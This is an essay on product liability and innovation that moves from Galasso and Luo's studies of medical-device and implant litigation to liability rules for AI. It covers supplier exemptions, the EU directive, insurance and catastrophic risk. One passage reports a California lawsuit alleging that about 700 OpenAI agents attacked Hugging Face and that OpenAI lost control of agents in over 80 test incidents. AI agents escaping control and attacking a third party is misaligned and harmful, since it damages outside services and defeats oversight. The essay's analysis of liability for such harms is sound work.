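Having fewer new products might be acceptable if they are better. Galasso and Luo found that devices introduced during a lawsuit had fewer injury and malfunction reports than those introduced before it, and that deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the reports. The improvement was even greater for devices introduced after the lawsuit. But they did not know how many patients had used each device, so a device with few reports might have sold badly. Doctors might also have kept the sickest patients away from devices in a category with a bad reputation.

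As a check that did not depend on use, they searched the titles and abstracts of 114,000 medical patents for words such as "safe", "reliable" and "failure". The share of patents that mentioned safety or a problem rose by 1.7 percentage points during litigation, compared with an overall average of about 6.6 percent, and returned to its earlier level when the litigation ended. Firms may have used these inventions in several later generations of devices, which would explain why the devices stayed safer after the research had returned to normal.

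Galasso and Luo concluded that American product liability does not substantially discourage investment in innovation, at least in medical devices. They based this on large firms, which can shift resources between divisions and survive years of litigation, while a small company with one product might not be able to. They also regarded a seven-year delay as a real drawback and suggested that a fixed time limit for mass litigation could shorten it. Liability did much more damage to medical implants, where it fell on polymer suppliers that earned very little from the implant business.

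## From medical implants to liability for AI

In the 1980s the American company Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. The FDA approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons thought highly of it. Several years later they found that implants were breaking apart and the bone around them was wasting away. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against using any more, and in June the company filed for bankruptcy.

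After Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the polymer. In the March 2019 version of *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, Galasso and Luo report 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

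American common law already protected suppliers like DuPont. A company that sells a sound material to an expert buyer is not normally liable for what the buyer makes of it. DuPont had relied on this rule since the 1950s, when it began telling implant makers to use their own medical judgment. But the rule did little to help a supplier that had to go through a trial to be protected by it. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits at the same time.

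In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that "unpredictable and excessive costs" meant it could no longer justify unrestricted sales to implant makers. It gave makers of permanent implants about a year to find other suppliers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped selling to them in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the others wanted buyers to promise to cover their legal costs and prove they had the insurance to do so. Galasso and Luo mention in their 2021 Brookings Institution article, *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, that some chip makers also refused to supply implant makers.

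### The effect on implants and polymers

To explain the withdrawal, Galasso and Luo model a supplier that sells the same material to a small, risky market and to safer markets that are θ times as large. Demand in the risky market at price p is 1 − p, and each unit sold there exposes the supplier to an expected liability cost of l. The supplier chooses the price that maximises

(p − l)(1 − p),

which is p = (1 + l)/2. As l rises, the material becomes more expensive and fewer implant makers find it worth developing new products. No customer will pay more than 1, so when l is above 1 the supplier leaves the risky market altogether. Its profit then falls from (1 + θ)/4 to θ/4. For polymer suppliers, implants were worth only 0.005 percent of their revenue from other industries, which would make θ about 20,000. Leaving would cost them one part in 20,000 of their profit, so they would have almost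 as much reason to develop new polymers as before.

Galasso and Luo tested this with patents applied for between 1985 and 1995 in about 2,700 narrow fields of medical technology, about a tenth of which were implant fields. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the failures had occurred, and compared the other implants with non-implant devices. After 1990, implant fields produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than expected, or 36 percent fewer. The gap grew over time, as it would if suppliers were leaving one after another.

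The percentage depends on what one assumes would have happened otherwise, because implant patenting still grew after 1990, but more slowly than patenting of other devices. The averages below follow from the figures in the 2019 version.

| Patents per field per year | Implants | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–89 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| 1990–95 | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| 1990–95, if implants had gained as many patents as other devices | 1.54 | 2.06 |
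| 1990–95, if implants had grown by the same percentage | 1.14 | 2.06 |

The 36 percent shortfall comes from comparing 0.98 with 1.54, but compared with 1.14 the shortfall is 14 percent. Galasso and Luo report an estimate based on percentage growth in the online appendix to the published article. It is also about 14 percent and is significant only at the 10 percent level. Another estimate, which uses patenting in 1972–82 to allow for differences between fields, is about 27 percent. Their estimates in numbers of patents are close to those of 2019, and the Brookings article puts the shortfall at about 35 percent. The evidence that implant invention slowed is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed by a third.

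The slowdown could also have come from patients' fear of all implants, or from implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. Foreign firms that sold implants in the United States faced the same patients and the same law, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the country. Their implant patenting fell by 0.11 patents per field relative to other devices, and that of US firms fell by 0.34 more than that. Foreign firms had fewer patents to lose, but the difference remained when Galasso and Luo used logarithms. Hospital records also showed no fall in implant operations relative to other procedures.

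Applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of implants fell too, by about half in the preferred estimate. Patenting of the affected polymers did not fall, even at DuPont.

The slowdown affected firms of all sizes, though it was smallest for the six companies with the most patents, which could afford to protect their suppliers or buy abroad. It also affected the most cited patents, which malpractice caps had not affected. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices in four categories, including pacemakers and artificial hips, cost patients, hospitals and producers between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year. They call the calculation illustrative because it does not fully subtract the injuries those devices would have caused.

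### The 1998 Act

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998 to bring suppliers back. The act exempts suppliers of implant materials or parts from liability, as long as what they sell is not defective and they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant. The common law already had similar rules, but the act let suppliers ask a court to dismiss a case early. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the act five times and won each time.

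Implant patenting by US firms began to recover soon after the act, and four or five years later the gap between implants and other devices had returned to its pre-1990 size. Implant patenting did not then rise above its earlier level relative to other devices, so Galasso and Luo think the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than delayed. They are cautious about crediting the act with the recovery, because device makers had meanwhile found other materials and offered suppliers better contracts, and the difference in implant patenting before and after the act was significant only at the 10 percent level.

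### How far an AI company resembles DuPont

Galasso and Luo expect the same thing to happen elsewhere when a large supplier sells an essential input to many industries, many of its customers are small firms that a successful lawsuit would bankrupt, and the risks are so hard to judge that the two sides cannot deal with them through insurance or contracts. They name AI and robotics as natural examples, because start-ups are important there and often build on data and software from much larger companies.

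An AI company could earn a larger share of its profit from risky customers than DuPont did. Suppose medicine and other risky uses make up a fifth of its sales, so that θ is 4. Leaving those markets would cost it 20 percent of its profit, so it would have good reason to try higher prices or a safer product first. In Galasso and Luo's basic model, however, the supplier still leaves if the expected liability on each sale is more than any customer would pay. A company that gave up a fifth of its business would probably also cut its own research, which DuPont did not do, so the damage could spread further than it did with implants.

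An AI company can also know more about its customers than DuPont did. DuPont could not track its polymer once it was in a patient's jaw, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, refuse some uses and correct faults after the sale. This weakens the case for an exemption. In the Brookings article, Galasso and Luo draw on work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who argued that a supplier should pay what a bankrupt producer cannot if the supplier can tell safe customers from unsafe ones, because it will then charge the unsafe ones more or turn them away. A company that lets anyone download its model has given up most of this control and is more like DuPont. Even a company that watches every request may not know how safe a customer's finished medical product is.

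DuPont's polymer was also free of defects, and the 1998 Act does not protect a supplier whose material is defective. If an AI model gives a hospital's software a wrong dose, the fault may lie in the model, in the software built around it, or in both. An exemption written like the 1998 Act would leave courts to decide where the fault lay, and suppliers might face much of the old uncertainty.

Some current proposals go in the opposite direction from the 1998 Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would treat the developers of the most powerful models as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability across the firms involved, so an injured person could collect the full damages from any one of them. If the start-up that made a product was bankrupt, a patient could then recover from the large developer,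 which would be in the position DuPont was in before it won its cases.

### The trade-offs in *Punishing Robots*

Galasso and Luo had discussed these choices before, in *Punishing Robots*, which they first presented at a conference in September 2017. The chapter describes what lawmakers would gain and lose from different rules but does not recommend a liability system for AI. The Brookings article adds some practical advice. The table draws on both.

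| Possible rule | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Producers pay instead of users | Producers have the data and can redesign the product | Users have less reason to train and take care |
| Federal safety rules replace state lawsuits | Firms know in advance what the law requires | Early standards may be poor and hard to change |
| Suppliers are exempt | They keep selling to small, risky firms | They have less reason to turn unsafe customers away |
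| Firms rely on insurance | A small firm can survive a claim | High premiums may keep small firms out |
| Products must record what happened | Disputes may settle sooner | Firms may manipulate the data |

An exemption can also change how firms organise themselves. Because the 1998 Act protects only suppliers that stay out of design and production, a similar act for AI might discourage a model developer from making finished products. Galasso and Luo also point out that the effect of liability depends on patents. A firm that can stop others from copying a safety feature can charge more for it. But if one firm's accident frightens customers away from a whole industry, a large firm may prefer to share the feature.

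In later work together, such as the 2024 Cato brief, Galasso and Luo mention AI mainly as a reason for studying liability.

### Producers and users

As machines take over more decisions, users have fewer chances to prevent an accident, so Galasso and Luo expected liability to move towards producers. They saw a difficulty while people still have to supervise the machine, because drivers who are not steering find it hard to stay alert, and a surgeon may not prepare well enough for a robot to fail. If users remain liable, they have a reason to train and to demand products that are easier to use. Lawmakers could also require training, for example through a special licence for self-driving cars.

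In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh model AI systems that give false answers and reach a similar conclusion. They find that the best rule may change as the technology develops, and that making the operator liable is worthwhile only if it gets the operator to monitor the system.

The European Union has shifted liability towards producers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product subject to strict liability, according to the insurer Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability*. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. The directive also covers makers of defective components, so it bears on Galasso and Luo's question about suppliers. De Boiscuillé (2026), in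 *New product liability in the Age of AI*, considers the directive only partly suited to the problems of evidence and the economics of digital products.

### Records, incident reports and the California lawsuit

Someone hurt by an AI system may find it very hard to show what went wrong. Galasso and Luo suggested that manufacturers might choose to build in data recording, because the two sides in a dispute settle more easily when they have the same information. If manufacturers did not, the law could require it. Galasso and Luo added that recording would help only if courts could understand the data and firms could not falsify it.

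*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) analyses medical AI whose developers also design the record that courts will later use to decide who was responsible. Developers may not need to falsify anything, because they can shape that record with future lawsuits in mind, just as a doctor may order an unnecessary test for legal protection. Letting manufacturers choose what to record therefore looks riskier than it did in *Punishing Robots*.

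In the Brookings article, Galasso and Luo recommended that manufacturers and operators report failures and accidents to a central agency, as they already do for drugs, medical devices, railways and aircraft. Part of their reasoning was that buyers pay for safety only when they know about the risks, as hospitals did after the CT scanner accidents.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after about 700 of the company's AI agents (programs that act with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory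 has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. Product liability would fit the case less well, because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not sold them to Hugging Face. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so there is no need to divide liability between the two. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations, which is hard for any company to predict.

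The lawsuit is also relevant to the choice between state courts and federal rules. When Galasso and Luo wrote *Punishing Robots*, the House of Representatives had just passed a bill to set national safety rules for self-driving cars, but the Senate never passed it. They thought such rules could reduce uncertainty and spare firms from meeting different standards in each state. But they doubted that federal agencies would know enough to write good standards while a technology was still changing quickly.

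### Insurance and very large harms

Galasso and Luo warned that insurance for AI might be expensive or unavailable at first, because insurers would have few past accidents on which to base premiums. This has begun to happen. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A large company can set money aside for claims, but a start-up whose policy contains such an exclusion may have to choose between taking the whole risk and staying out of the market.

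Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for businesses could leave the injured people it is meant to protect worse off if lawmakers ignore what insurers can cover. If an uninsured firm goes bankrupt, its victims may get very little compensation and may then look for a richer supplier to sue.

Some harms could be too large for any firm to pay for. Suppose an AI company has $20 billion in assets, and its system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to lose at most $20 million a year, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Research that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $10 million to the company. Galasso and Luo's formula for research effort still applies, but H, the cost of an injury to the firm,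 is far below the harm to everyone else.

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study this problem for products that share control with a human user, such as self-driving cars. They find that making firms pay more than the actual damage for ordinary accidents can help, because it discourages them from giving the machine too much control. This can leave society better off even if it also reduces research. The right liability rule also leads firms to do an efficient amount of research that makes AI safer in general, but no rule is fully efficient when the research is aimed only at the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better.

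The examples in *Punishing Robots* are mostly car crashes and surgical accidents, which a large firm can usually pay for. Chen and Hua's result is relevant to Galasso and Luo's question about regulation and courts because it gives a reason for regulation that does not depend on reducing uncertainty for firms.

An essay in the magazine Noema, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, proposes punitive damages instead. If an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would also pay for the larger risk, while it still had the money to do so. But courts would have to put a value on a disaster that did not happen, and their estimates could vary widely. That uncertainty might lead a small firm, or a supplier that earned little from the product, to leave the market.
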